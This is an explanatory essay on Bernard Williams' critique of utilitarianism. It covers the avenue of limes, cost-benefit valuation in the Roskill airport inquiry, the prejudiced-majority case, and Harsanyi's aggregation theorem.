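# Bernard Williams' critique of utilitarianism and the reduction of goodness to a single currency

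## What utilitarianism adds up, and what Williams objected to

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone equally. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill made it famous in Britain in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, at first mainly as a standard for legislators. It has had defenders ever since, both as a guide to policy and as a personal morality. Bernard Williams (1929–2003), a British philosopher who taught at Cambridge, Berkeley and Oxford, was one of its sharpest critics. He thought that utilitarians have too few ideas to describe moral life, since they treat very different goods as interchangeable and treat the things a person lives for as amounts to be added to a total. He often argued from short cases, such as a landowner who is about to lose an avenue of limes, or a chemist who needs a job and abhors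 the only one on offer. Understanding these cases requires a fairly exact picture of the theory.

### The three parts of the theory

In their introduction to *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (1982), a collection they edited, Williams and the economist Amartya Sen define utilitarianism as "a species of welfarist consequentialism", the one that "requires simply adding up individual welfares or utilities" (quoted in *Human Welfare*, London Review of Books).

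That line holds three separate claims. Consequentialism is the wider view that acts are right or wrong according to the value of the states of affairs they bring about. Welfarism adds that the value of a state of affairs depends only on how well off people are in it. The remaining claim concerns aggregation, the combining of different people's gains and losses into one total, and it says that the way to combine them is to add. If u1 is the utility (the quantity of well-being) of one person, u2 that of another, and so on for n people, then

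W = u1 + u2 + ... + un

and the right act is whichever available act leads to the largest W.

Suppose a village of three people, all equally well off, has money for one project. A clinic would raise Ann's well-being by 5 units, Bill's by 4 and Carol's by 3. A concert hall would raise Ann's by 14, leave Bill's unchanged and lower Carol's by 1, because she lives next door. The clinic yields 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 and the hall 14 + 0 − 1 = 13, so the village ought to build the hall.

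Each part of the theory excludes something from this calculation. Under consequentialism, if the council had promised Carol the clinic, breaking that promise would count only through its effects. Under welfarism, if an old chapel had to come down to make room for the hall, its loss would count only to the extent that it left somebody worse off. And because the theory ranks outcomes by their sum, it makes no difference that Ann gets all the gains while Carol loses out. Someone could reject any one of these claims and keep the other two.

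### Smart's defence

*Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973) contains one essay for the theory, by the Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart, and one against it, by Williams. Smart's essay revises a monograph he published in 1961. He offers no proof of utilitarianism, and he thinks ultimate moral principles express attitudes. He appeals to generalized benevolence, a wish for the happiness of all mankind (or perhaps all sentient beings) in which the agent counts himself neither more nor less than anyone else. He has no argument for readers who lack this wish, but he asks those who have it why they would follow a rival theory's rule of duty when doing so leads to avoidable misery.

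Smart has to decide what the numbers measure. For Bentham they measured pleasure, so the children's game of push-pin was as good as poetry if it gave as much pleasure. Mill ranked some pleasures above others, and G. E. Moore thought that knowledge could have value without any pleasure in it. Smart expresses the difference in rough algebra. For Mill, pleasantness works like x in x × y × z, so the whole product is zero when x is zero. For Moore, it works like x in (x + 1) × y × z, so the product need not be zero when x is. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats with electrodes in certain regions of the brain would neglect food to keep pressing a lever that delivered the current. Smart imagines a man who does his full share of work and spends his evenings stimulating his own brain in the same way, with no ill effects. The man is contented and enjoys himself,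 and a utilitarian who counts only pleasure would have to call a society of such people a success. Smart hesitates to agree, and suggests that "happy" partly expresses the speaker's approval of a way of living.

Williams found this evasive. A strict utilitarian can approve or disapprove only by appeal to further satisfaction, and by hypothesis the man at the switch has plenty of that. In his own essay, Williams used "utility" as economists usually do, so that people are better off when they get what they want or prefer, whatever sensations come with it. The two measures can differ, since most people now would prefer not to become electrode operators, though they would enjoy it once they had started.

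Smart would also have liked to avoid the arithmetic. He proposes that we imagine the total future outcome of each act and ask which one a benevolent person would prefer, which only requires ranking the outcomes. But we rarely know the total outcome. At best we can assign probabilities to separate effects, such as a likely small benefit next year and an unlikely large harm the year after, and then we have to weigh them against each other. Smart admits that he therefore needs something like a calculus after all, and that the theory lacks a secure foundation until someone produces an adequate account of objective probability. He adds, fairly, that ordinary prudence has the same problem.

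Two further distinctions come up in almost every reply to Williams. Direct utilitarians judge each act by its own consequences, while indirect utilitarians judge acts by rules or dispositions, and judge those by their consequences. If keeping a promise will do slightly more harm than good, in a society where promise-keeping in general does great good, a direct utilitarian will say that I should break it, while an indirect one may say that I should keep it. Smart defends the direct form and calls the alternative "rule worship", because he thinks anyone who values rules for the sake of human happiness has no reason to follow one when he knows that doing so will reduce happiness. He also cites David Lyons, who argued in 1965 that one version of the indirect form collapses into the direct one, because the rule ought to include every beneficial exception.

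The other distinction is between a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is a way of deciding what to do. Smart does not want people calculating all day. A man who sees someone drowning should jump in, since rescue is almost always for the best and there is no time to inquire. If this happens near Berchtesgaden in 1938 and the person turns out to be Hitler, the rescuer had a good motive but did the wrong thing. Williams doubted that a direct utilitarian could keep the two so separate. He argued that on such a theory the question of which act is right matters chiefly at the moment of decision, so a doctrine about right acts soon becomes a doctrine about what to ask oneself. R. Eugene Bales had argued the opposite in 1971, that the theory's failure as a procedure would have no bearing on whether it was true as a criterion. The disagreement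 matters because many of Williams' complaints concern what it would be like to think as a utilitarian.

Utilitarianism's appeal is easy to understand, and Williams acknowledged it. *Bernard Williams'ın Faydacı Ahlak Anlayışını Eleştirisi* (Aytış, 2017), a Turkish study of the critique, reports four attractions that Williams listed in 1972. The theory needs no religious premise. It is based on happiness, which looks like something everybody wants. It turns moral problems, at least in principle, into empirical calculations with a definite answer, and it supplies a common currency for comparing every claim on us. Aytış notes that Williams contested all of these except the freedom from religion. Smart valued the same features and thought the theory congenial to a scientific temper. Williams saw a temptation in them, because he suspected that people drawn to utilitarianism find moral unclarity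 more alarming than even an insuperable technical difficulty, such as collecting the facts about everyone's preferences, which may be impossible.

### Williams' texts and his four charges

Williams says at the outset of his half of the book that he is not answering Smart point by point. He agrees with Smart that utilitarianism, consistently carried through, is a distinctive way of looking at human action. Smart found its distinctive features mostly agreeable, and to Williams some of them seemed "horrible". He had been writing on the subject for some years by then and came back to it for two more decades:

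- 1965: "Ethical Consistency", a paper on what becomes of an obligation that a person rightly overrides.
- 1972: *Morality*, a short introduction to ethics that ends with a chapter on utilitarianism.
- 1973: "A Critique of Utilitarianism", his essay in the book with Smart.
- 1976: "Persons, Character and Morality", on the projects that give a person a reason to go on living.
- 1979: "Conflicts of Values", where he rejects the idea of a common currency. *Moral Luck* (1981) reprints this paper and the one from 1976.
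- 1982: *Utilitarianism and Beyond*, the collection he edited with Sen.
- 1985: *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, his most sustained book on ethics. The London Review of Books' review of it picks out his resistance to reducing all ethical considerations to a single kind.
- 1995: a collection containing *What Does Intuitionism Imply?*, on moral views with several basic principles and no fixed order among them, and, in a separate volume, a set of replies to his critics.

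Four charges run through these texts. They are easy to confuse, and an answer to one may leave the others standing.

One of Williams' objections is that different kinds of goods are not interchangeable. To add satisfactions up, a utilitarian must assume that enough of one kind can compensate for the loss of another. Williams saw this assumption in the proverb about not crying over spilt milk, which he thought utilitarians were fond of. The proverb suggests that anything a person might cry over is replaceable, like milk.

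Another objection is that a sum hides what matters about its parts. In the village, 13 beats 12, but the totals don't show how Carol fares. Utilitarians often reply that the sum already accounts for fairness, because unequal outcomes breed resentment, which lowers the total. Williams thought this gets things backwards. Carol has grounds for resentment because she is worse off, and the outcome would still be unfair if she were too meek to resent it. He also pointed out that we can compare people's well-being without adding it up. John Rawls' maximin rule, for instance, favours the outcome in which the worst-off person does best, and it would give the village its clinic. This objection therefore applies to adding up well-being, but not to consequentialism itself.

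A third charge, that utilitarians misdescribe the relation between agents and their acts, does apply to consequentialism. If only states of affairs have ultimate value, then a person deciding what to do is just someone who happens to be in a position to affect outcomes, and his own deepest convictions are one more set of satisfactions for him to take into account. Williams' objection from integrity is part of this charge. By integrity he meant the unity between a person's actions and the convictions they flow from. Łukomska (2022), in *Moralność wyalienowana*, argues that opposition to this picture of agency is the main motive for the whole critique.

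Finally, Williams held that people cannot openly live by utilitarianism. Smart treats praise and blame like any other acts, which a utilitarian should perform when they do good, even if that sometimes means praising what he does not approve of. But blame changes people's conduct largely because they take it as a judgement on what they deserve, and it loses some of its effect once they know that the speaker cares only about that effect. The practice therefore works only while most people misunderstand it. This objection concerns who should believe the theory and what everyone else should believe, rather than any single component of the theory.

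Williams called the common element in all this "simple-mindedness", which he defined as "having too few thoughts and feelings to match the world as it really is". He thought utilitarians were alarmingly good at combining it with technical complexity, so he was not calling them unintelligent. He allowed that people often get by with simple-mindedness in private life, but he thought it disqualified utilitarianism altogether in politics. The book chapter *Critique of utilitarianism* records that he later regretted "an excess of polemical assertiveness" in the essay but never gave up its claims. He made a similar complaint in 1985, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) quotes. He said that moral theorists typically assume we have too many ethical ideas, some of them mere prejudices, when our real trouble is that we have too few.

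A utilitarian can fairly answer that simplicity is a virtue in a theory. Smart believed that ordinary moral thinking is often muddled and carries traces of discarded metaphysics, and that our moral feelings are probably somewhat chaotic after so many different kinds of upbringing. If he was right, a theory that fits all of those feelings would be a bad one. Williams distrusted this argument. Thomas, in *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (2024), describes him as thinking that his fellow philosophers claimed a misplaced authority over ordinary ethical experience. But to support his charge of simple-mindedness, Williams also has to identify particular thoughts that utilitarians discard and show that we have good reason to keep them, which his cases are meant to do.

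### How Williams meant his cases

Philosophers commonly use cases as counterexamples, arguing that a theory is false because it implies that someone should do something plainly wrong. Smart's standing reply to such arguments was to keep the theory and give up the intuition. Williams said that he was doing something else. He wrote in 1973 that the question to put to a reader is "do you really accept utilitarianism's way of looking at the question?", and he put that ahead of whether the reader agrees with utilitarianism's answer. In his 1995 replies, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said that any resonance his stories might have is "not the sound of a principle being dented by an intuition".

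Williams' best-known case supports his denial that his objection depends on utilitarianism reaching the wrong verdict. Jim, a traveller, can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, and Williams supposed that the utilitarian is probably right about what Jim should do. He objected that utilitarianism makes the answer obvious and reaches it without asking whether it matters that Jim would be the one to kill. But his critique does depend partly on verdicts, since he said outright that the utilitarian solution would be wrong in the chemist's case.

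He also conceded that invented cases can beg the question. They limit the options arbitrarily and place the agent in a situation without saying how he got there. He said that a reader who finds this crippling should rework the case in a richer form. But he rejected the refusal to discuss imagined situations at all, because we think about actual choices partly by asking what we would say if the facts were somewhat different.

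On this reading of the cases, a utilitarian has to show either that the neglected consideration can enter the sum without turning into something else, or that we would be better off without it. Finding an overlooked side effect that reverses the total is not enough, because Williams' complaint was never mainly about the total. A weakness of his method is that he had no further principle to compel agreement from a reader who sees what the utilitarian leaves out and does not miss it. He wrote that, in the end, everyone has to reflect on what they would be prepared to live with.

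## The avenue of limes, and whether every loss can be compensated

Towards the end of his half of Smart and Williams, Williams imagines a landowner whose avenue of lime trees stands in the way of a new motorway. The man asks for one penny in compensation. He thinks that nothing could make up for the loss, so a penny will do as well as any other sum.

Williams gives the case a single sentence and calls the man intransigent, so he was not presenting him as an example to follow. He wanted a case that would challenge the utilitarian assumption that goods are interchangeable, which he called the substitutability of satisfactions. Williams called the belief that something must compensate for any finite loss "just a dogma", one more familiar to most people as the saying that every man has his price.

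### The Kaldor–Hicks test

Williams found the assumption in a test that economists use to judge whether a change is an improvement. Almost every public project leaves somebody worse off, so a government that acted only when nobody lost would hardly act at all. *The Costly Betrayal of Cost-Benefit's Promise* (Cayford, 2023) credits papers that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks published in 1939 with saving economists' standing as advisers on policy. Under their test, a change is an improvement if the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still have something left over, even if they never pay them.

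Suppose the motorway is worth £10 million to drivers, over and above what it costs to build, and the landowner is the only loser. Let U stand for how well off he is by his own lights, and w for his present wealth. His price is the smallest sum c for which

U(w + c, no limes) ≥ U(w, limes)

and the road passes if c is less than £10 million. The verdict depends on what the analyst writes down for c.

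| What the analyst enters for the limes | Gain minus loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| £2 million, a price the owner names | £8 million | Build |
| £12 million, a price the owner names | −£2 million | Do not build |
| No finite sum, because he has no price | No finite answer | Never build, whatever the gain |
| One penny, taking his request literally | £9,999,999.99 | Build |
| £300,000, the most he could pay to save them | £9.7 million | Build |

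If the owner has no price, the inequality fails for every value of c. His preferences are still logical. He can rank any two outcomes, he prefers more money to less, and he ranks keeping the limes at his present wealth above every outcome without them. But the test is useless in his case, since a road worth £10 billion would fail it just as a road worth £10 would. And an official who entered the penny he asked for would assign almost no value to an avenue whose loss no sum could make up for.

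The analyst gets the £300,000 by asking what the owner would pay to keep the limes, rather than what he would accept for them, and the owner cannot pay more than he has. Adams (1993), in *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, an attack on cost-benefit analysis (adding up a project's gains and losses in money), explains the difference with an example adapted from the economist E. J. Mishan. A smoker and a non-smoker share a railway compartment. If the company allows smoking, the non-smoker has to buy his clean air, and his income limits what he can offer. If the company forbids it, the smoker has to make the offer, and a desperately ill asthmatic may turn down a very large one. Asking the landowner what he would pay therefore assumes that he has no right to the trees. Adams points out that the test's moral appeal depends on the idea that the losers could be left no worse off, which requires asking what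 they would accept. The British Treasury's guidance at the time discussed only what people would pay.

### The church at Stewkley

Williams had already described the dilemma of people who publicly defend something like the limes in the chapter on utilitarianism in *Morality* (1972). His examples were the old part of a town, and dignity as well as comfort for patients in a geriatric unit. If defenders refuse to quantify such a value, it is left out of the calculation. If they put a figure on it, they misrepresent what they care about and usually lose anyway, because the figure is too small to change the result.

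British readers had a recent example in the commission that the government set up in 1968, under the High Court judge Sir Eustace Roskill, to choose a site for a third London airport. Its terms of reference, listed in the National Archives' *Board of Trade* catalogue, covered planning, noise, amenity, defence and cost, "including the need for cost/benefit analysis". The commissioners narrowed some 80 sites to four. Boyle (2015) counts 246 witnesses and ten million spoken words. In their report of January 1971, all the commissioners except the planner Colin Buchanan recommended Cublington, in Buckinghamshire, over sites that included Foulness, on the Thames estuary.

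An airport at Cublington would have meant the loss of the Norman church at Stewkley. According to Adams, the commission represented that loss by the church's fire insurance value, £50,000. (It valued a human life at £9,300.) Boyle says instead that someone on the research team suggested the figure as a joke, and the story then reached the press. On either account, the figure illustrates the second half of Williams' dilemma. Insurance value is roughly what an insurer would pay out after a fire, but the people who wanted to keep the church were not objecting to the loss of a usable building. The figure was also too small to affect the choice of site. By Boyle's account, Foulness came out £100 million more expensive than Cublington, so the church made up one two-thousandth of the difference, and even valuing it at a hundred times as much would not have saved it.

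The commissioners called the noise in the Vale of Aylesbury and the loss of the church "harsh sacrifices", though they added that the church could be moved, in extracts reprinted in Action Forum's *Diary of Third London Airport at Foulness* (1971). They reluctantly declined to accept that these sacrifices outweighed Cublington's advantages. Anthony Crosland, who had set up the commission as a minister, defended it in the Commons debate of March 1971 (Hansard, 1971). He called it "wholly untrue" that the commissioners had ignored non-economic arguments or relied entirely on a dubious cost-benefit analysis, since page after page of the report dealt with noise, regional planning and the environment. If he was right, the silly figure of £50,000 for the church did not keep its loss out of the decision, because the commissioners also weighed that loss in words and still preferred Cublington.

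A ridiculous valuation can also accompany a sound recommendation. The economist Kay (2019), in *The price of everything*, calls the £50,000 absurd but thinks the commission reached the right answer. The government disagreed. According to Needham's timeline, the prime minister, Edward Heath, chose Foulness in April 1971, and a Labour government abandoned that scheme in July 1974. The defenders of Stewkley therefore won in the end, which counts against Williams' "usually". But they won because ministers set the calculation aside, not because anyone had found a better figure for the church.

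### Half a loaf

Defenders of quantification can admit that their figures are rough and that some goods resist measurement. They can still argue that it is better to measure what we can than to rely on unsystematic hunches.

Williams thought that this half-a-loaf argument contained an illusion. When officials measure some considerations and leave out others, they not only supply part of the answer but also lend prestige to what they have measured, give it too large a role in the decision, and push everything else further away. He compared this to the natural sciences, where researchers ask questions in the areas where they have experimental techniques for answering them. Anyone who uses the argument, he wrote, must suppose that selective measurement does not bias the result and that taking in further considerations will be more of the same work. Williams said that both suppositions are often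 false.

Some of the evidence from the airport inquiry supports him. The commissioners' main objection to Foulness was that passengers would find it hard to reach. They estimated that in 1991 it would handle some 12 million fewer passenger journeys than an inland site, a loss they could forecast and cost. Regional planning was harder to handle. In the Lords debate of February 1971 (Hansard, 1971), a speaker complained that the research team had designed its analysis before it had the South-East planning team's recommendations. The director of the planning team had told the commission that cost-benefit techniques were not yet good enough to assess the issue on a regional scale. Adams repeats a joke from the time about a horse and rabbit stew made with one of each. The commission examined the rabbit, meaning the local effects it could turn into cash, in enormous detail, and took a very quick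 look at the horse, meaning the wider social and environmental effects of more flying.

Kay later gave the example of the Department for Transport's appraisal model, which priced an hour of a taxi passenger's time at £13.57 and an hour of the driver's at £9.94. Because so much in the model depends on the value of time, the argument over a high-speed line from London to Birmingham turned to whether business travellers with laptops get work done on trains. Kay thought it much more important to ask whether fast links to the capital help provincial cities or drain them, but there is little data on that.

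Williams' claim about bias concerns how officials and committees behave, and a utilitarian can accept it without giving up any of the theory. If selective measurement leads to worse decisions, utilitarians have a reason to measure less, or to mark clearly what has not been measured. Judgement without measurement is also biased, towards whatever is vivid or has articulate supporters. The Department of the Environment, in the policy guide that Adams criticises, told civil servants not to disregard a cost simply because it was hard to quantify. Adams objected that it then treated such costs as residuals whose cash value could be deduced from the rest. The half-a-loaf argument is therefore a strong warning about practice, but a fairly weak objection to the claim that well-being is what matters.

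### People who will not name a price

Roskill's researchers also found people like the landowner. When they asked householders what it would take to compensate them for moving away from their area, a significant proportion implied that no price would. In a textbook on cost-benefit analysis that Adams quotes, David Pearce wrote that these replies seemed inconsistent with the general view that "each man has his price". The literature thus used the proverb that Williams mocked in earnest. The researchers dealt with the replies by capping them at an arbitrary level. Suppose that nine households ask for £5,000 each and a tenth says no sum would be enough. With a cap of £20,000 the total loss is £65,000, and with a cap of £200,000 it is £245,000. The cap, a figure that no householder gave, could therefore account for nearly all the difference between a cheap site and an expensive one.

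People who refuse to name a price are probably sometimes just holding out for a better one, as an economist may suspect, and plenty of people will sell some peace and quiet. *Evaluation of Noise Nuisance* describes trials that paid people to keep a machine playing recorded traffic noise at home for a fixed period, an idea that consultants first put to the Roskill commission. In the first trial, 39 people, 43 per cent of those approached, agreed to have it in their main bedroom for between £5 and £8. But putting up with a machine that goes back at the end of the trial is a much smaller matter than losing one's home.

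Psychologists have studied the refusals more directly. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues had people read about Robert, a hospital administrator. In one version, Robert could save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a $1 million liver transplant, or spend the money on other things the hospital needed. In another, he had one liver and two dying boys. The researchers also varied what he decided and whether he decided quickly or after long thought. When he had to choose between the two boys, readers thought better of him for taking his time. When he had to choose between a boy and money, they thought worse of him for taking his time, even if he saved Johnny, because he had treated it as an open question.

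Jeremy Ginges and colleagues tested the idea in a real conflict in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007). They presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each deal required the participants' own side to give up something important, such as land or the refugees' right of return. Some participants saw only that concession, while others saw it with either a material benefit or a symbolic concession by the other side over something it held sacred. Many had said beforehand that no benefit could justify giving way on the issue. Among them, the material benefit increased anger and support for violence, while the symbolic concession reduced both. In 2010, Morteza Dehghani and colleagues found that material incentives backfired in a similar way among the minority of Iranians who regarded their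 country's nuclear programme as sacred.

These results count against the idea that every refusal is a bid. If the refusers had only been asking for more, a better offer should have brought them closer to agreement, but it drove them further away. The results only partly support the landowner, though, because the people in Ginges' study softened when the other side gave up something of the same kind. They would consider an exchange, but not for money. Other refusals are less firm than they sound. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000) that people who claim a value admits no trade-offs will often allow some after trying to think of counterexamples, or when the harm is small and unlikely enough.

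People can also be sincere but wrong. Spending a million dollars on equipment instead of on Johnny might save more children, and Robert's critics wanted him not to think about those children. Williams also needs to claim that refusing is sometimes reasonable, which no survey could establish.

### Three replies

Utilitarians most often reply that their unit is well-being, and that money is only a convenient proxy for it. Suppose that losing the limes lowers the landowner's well-being by 50 units, and that no amount of money could raise it by more than 30, because he finds less and less use for money as he gets more of it. No sum will then compensate him, although his loss is finite. If 20,000 drivers each gain a hundredth of a unit from the road, they gain 200 units between them, and total well-being rises by 150. A utilitarian can therefore agree with everything the landowner says about compensation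 and still build the road. The Kaldor–Hicks test does not allow this, because it measures a loss only by the price that someone puts on it.

The choice of unit can matter a great deal in practice. New Economics Foundation's *Aircraft noise more damaging to wellbeing than previously thought* (2026) compares two official British figures for what an extra decibel of night-time aircraft noise costs a household each year. The existing guidance puts it at £110. A new study for the Department for Transport, based on the effect on people's well-being, puts it at £3,100 or more, about 28 times as much. A difference that large could easily change the outcome of an airport inquiry. The researchers changed how they measured the loss, but they still assumed that income could make up for it, since the £3,100 is the extra income a household would need to offset its lost well-being.

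Williams anticipated this reply. In 1972 he allowed that utilitarians need not believe that the common currency of happiness is money. But he thought they were still committed to the view that no values are ultimately incommensurable, and he added that money is the only obvious common measure. In the calculation with 20,000 drivers, nobody compensates the landowner, but the drivers' saved minutes still substitute for the trees. The calculation also counts his loss as a drop in his own well-being, though he may think the avenue should stand whether or not he is there to enjoy it. The appeal to well-being therefore fully answers the complaint about prices, but it answers Williams' deeper complaint about substitution only if utilitarians can also show that nothing important is lost when they count a concern for the trees as an amount of the owner's satisfaction.

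Others reply that even if the minister refuses to put a price on the limes, he must still choose whether to run the motorway through the avenue. A contributor to the Cato Institute's *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a set of replies to the political scientist Steven Kelman, wrote that "to govern is to choose" and accused officials of betraying the people they work for when they prefer not to know the consequences. If the minister spends £4 million on a detour, he has in effect treated the limes as worth at least £4 million, even if he calls them priceless. If he then refuses to spend £1 million to save a finer avenue in the next county, people who love trees are entitled to ask why.

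This is a good argument against anyone who thinks he can avoid responsibility for a choice by refusing to count, and its point about consistency is strong where the goods are of the same kind, as when two avenues or two ways of saving lives compete for one budget. But Williams never denied that governments have to choose. The £4 million is a figure an observer works out after the minister has decided. It does not follow that the minister decided by comparing amounts, or that he should have. In his later papers on conflicting values, Williams took up the separate question of whether someone could rationally compare a road with an avenue without a common unit. Until somebody shows that the minister could not do so, this reply leaves Williams' position largely intact.

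The hardest objection for Williams to answer is that if a loss can be beyond compensation, one stubborn owner could block every road in the country. Adams, himself a critic of cost-benefit analysis, argued that a single infinite loss makes the whole calculation useless, that this gives every loser a veto, and that there is no practical test of whether someone's loss is really beyond price. The mother of a child killed on the old road may also say, with at least as much justice as the landowner, that nothing could compensate for another death like it, and then the analyst has to subtract one infinity from another.

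Williams could say that the analyst introduces the infinite cost. The landowner asked for a penny, and his loss becomes infinite only when somebody insists on entering his answer in the sum. Williams made the same point about political groups whose views on what the state should be like are not ones they can trade off. An administrator can see such people as an obstacle that would cost an indefinitely large amount to remove, but they cannot see themselves that way, and their thinking is as much political thought as the administrator's. If they are powerful or determined enough, they may force a different kind of settlement, such as a federal constitution. This does not commit Williams to giving every objector a veto. A government may fell the limes to make way for the road, as long as it does not tell the owner that it has compensated him for his loss.

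That is a consistent position, but it gives an official planning a motorway very little help. He still needs to distinguish between the man who asks for a penny and a neighbour who has noticed that holding out pays, and to know how much weight an uncompensable loss should carry once it no longer counts as infinite. Williams mentions one possible structure, a ranking in which some criteria apply only after others are satisfied, but if avenues of limes came first, they would block the road just as an infinite price does. A utilitarian can answer the official's question, at least in principle, but Williams replied that an answer is worth little if the method gets it by leaving out what people were arguing about.

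## The prejudiced majority, and whether every satisfaction counts

Unlike the landowner's attachment to his limes, some feelings fit all too easily into a utilitarian sum. In his half of Smart and Williams, Williams briefly describes a racial minority who do the other citizens no harm and may even do them a little good. The other citizens are so prejudiced that they find it very disagreeable to see these people, or even to know that they are there. Somebody proposes removing the minority. Williams does not specify how, and says only that removal may be unpleasant for them. He also assumes that any programme to change the majority's feelings would probably be slow and ineffective.

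Williams gives no figures. Suppose a million people would each gain 1 unit of well-being if the minority were gone, and each of its thousand members would lose 500.

Gain to the majority: 1,000,000 × 1 = 1,000,000

Loss to the minority: 1,000 × 500 = 500,000

Removing the minority raises the total by 500,000 units, so a utilitarian who counts everyone's feelings should support it. The minority would be safe only if each member stood to lose more than 1,000 units. They are least safe when they are few and hated. If there were only 500 of them, their total loss would fall to 250,000 units, and if the majority disliked them twice as much, the majority's gain from removing them would double.

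### Whether to count the discomfort

A utilitarian might refuse to count the majority's discomfort. Since the minority does no harm, a clear-headed utilitarian would not feel such disgust, or would try to discount it if he did. Williams thought it unreasonable for a utilitarian to give other people's disgust full weight while giving his own none. The utilitarian might therefore leave out any pain that people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards.

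But this principle applies to more than prejudice. Suppose that someone thinks an act is wrong, although a utilitarian calculation shows that it is for the best. He will feel terrible if he does it, but only because he holds a non-utilitarian view, so the principle also excludes his distress. Yet utilitarians often appeal to such distress to explain why the total does not favour some repugnant act. Williams argues that they must either count both the prejudice and the distress, and perhaps end up supporting persecution, or exclude both, and give no weight to a decent person's horror at what he has to do.

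The principle is not very plausible in any case. A child who is terrified of a harmless dog is really suffering, and a utilitarian has as much reason to comfort her as to treat a grazed knee. Williams acknowledged that classical utilitarians counted every form of happiness and unhappiness, but argued that they could not keep doing so without startling results.

Smart was prepared to count every satisfaction. He imagined a universe with only one sentient being, who wrongly believes that others exist and are in torment, and who delights in the thought. Smart judged this better than a universe with no sentient beings, because the sadist is happy and there is nobody for him to harm. He thought we find this repugnant because sadists in our world nearly always do harm, so we come to dislike their pleasure in itself, just as we would dislike cheese if we had received an electric shock every time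 we tasted it as children. On this view, the majority's relief is good in itself, and the objection to removing the minority has to come from the other effects of doing so.

### Side effects and changing attitudes

Those effects could be large. When critics accused utilitarians of permitting atrocities for the sake of a better future, Smart pointed to the brutalization of the people who order them and carry them out, and to how badly we predict large-scale events. Both points apply here. Officials would have to hunt the minority down, other small groups would fear being next, and people used to hating one set of neighbours might come to hate another. These harms would reverse the result if they totalled just over 500,000 units, or about half a unit per inhabitant. The appeal to side effects is a very strong argument against any real proposal of this kind.

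A utilitarian can also compare removal with changing people's attitudes. If a programme of education took 200,000 units to run and cured everyone's disgust, the total would rise by 800,000, compared with 500,000 for removal, and nobody would have to leave. If it cured only half the majority, the total would rise by 300,000, which is less than removal would achieve. The programme does better than removal only if it works on more than 70 per cent of the majority, which is why Williams needed to assume that such efforts mostly fail.

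Indirect utilitarians have a further reply. The economist John Harsanyi argued, in a 1977 essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, that we should judge a moral rule by assuming that everybody knows about it and adjusts to it. His example was making promises, but the argument also applies here. If the rule were to expel any group that enough people disliked, every small group would live in fear, and the majority would have a reason to hold on to its dislike. However, Smart reports a warning from the philosopher H. J. McCloskey that unjust systems, like unjust acts, might sometimes be more useful than just ones.

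Williams distrusted such appeals to remote effects. He thought utilitarians often accept flimsy hypotheses about these effects because they lead to the respectable answer, and would demand better evidence for a hypothesis that favoured an unconventional act. Even well-supported hypotheses seem to supply the wrong reason for opposing persecution. A utilitarian who opposes the expulsion because he thinks the side effects come to 600,000 units would have to support it if he learned that they come to 400,000. Most opponents of persecution would not think their view had ever depended on that figure.

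Smart accepted that utilitarians face this problem. In McCloskey's best-known case, a sheriff can prevent riots that will kill hundreds of people only by framing and executing an innocent man. Smart was unhappy about it, but agreed that a utilitarian must tell the sheriff to go ahead if the facts are as described. He added that the alternative, hundreds of painful deaths, is also hard to accept. That defence is much weaker for expelling the minority, where the alternative is only that a great many people stay uncomfortable.

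### Equal totals and unequal shares

The expulsion imposes a large loss on each of a few people for a small gain to each of many. A utilitarian does not object to this pattern in itself. Williams made the point by comparing societies with the same number of people and the same total well-being. Suppose two societies have ten people each. In one, everyone has 5 units of well-being. In the other, nine people have 1 unit each and the tenth has 41. Both have a total of 50 and an average of 5, so a utilitarian has no reason to prefer either. Williams called it "just silly" to say that there is nothing to choose between them.

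He also considered an argument for maximising the average. Morality is impersonal, so it should not matter who I am. The best society might therefore be the one in which a randomly chosen citizen is best off, which might seem to be the one with the highest average. Williams replied that a random citizen is much more likely to fall below the average in an unequal society. In the example, the chance is nine in ten in the unequal society and zero in the equal one.

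A defender of averages can answer that this ignores how well off the tenth person is. The expected result of the draw is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 41 = 5, which is what the equal society guarantees. Whether a sensible person would be indifferent between the two depends on what the numbers measure. If they are incomes in thousands of pounds, hardly anyone would take the gamble. But Harsanyi measured utility by people's choices between gambles, so if a person refused this one, we would have given the outcomes the wrong numbers on his scale.

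### Harsanyi's theorem

The method comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose Ann likes bananas best and coconuts least, and give these the values 1 and 0. If she thinks a strawberry is as good as an even chance of a banana or a coconut, the strawberry gets 0.5. If she thinks it is only as good as a 10 per cent chance of a banana and a 90 per cent chance of a coconut, it gets 0.1.

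Critics, including Rawls, objected that such numbers only reflect people's attitudes to gambling. Harsanyi replied with the example of a man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. At those odds, the bet makes sense only if winning matters to him at least 1,000 times as much as losing the $5, even though the prize is only 200 times the stake. Perhaps he badly needs a deposit for a car. His choice to gamble is evidence of how much he cares about each outcome.

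In 1955 Harsanyi used utilities of this kind in what is probably the best positive argument for adding up. He started from three premises:

- Each person ranks risky prospects consistently. He can compare any two of them, and his rankings do not go round in circles. Adding the same chance of some third thing to both prospects does not reverse his preference, and a small enough chance of a very good or very bad outcome does not reverse it either.
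- The moral ranking of prospects, made from an impartial point of view, is consistent in the same way.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally. If it is also better for someone, it is morally better. Economists call this a Pareto condition.

These premises imply that the moral value of a prospect is a weighted sum of the utilities of the people in it. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, says that the moral observer's utility function is affine in those of the individuals, which means that it is the sum of each person's utility multiplied by a fixed weight, perhaps plus a constant. If we also require that everyone be treated alike, the weights are equal.

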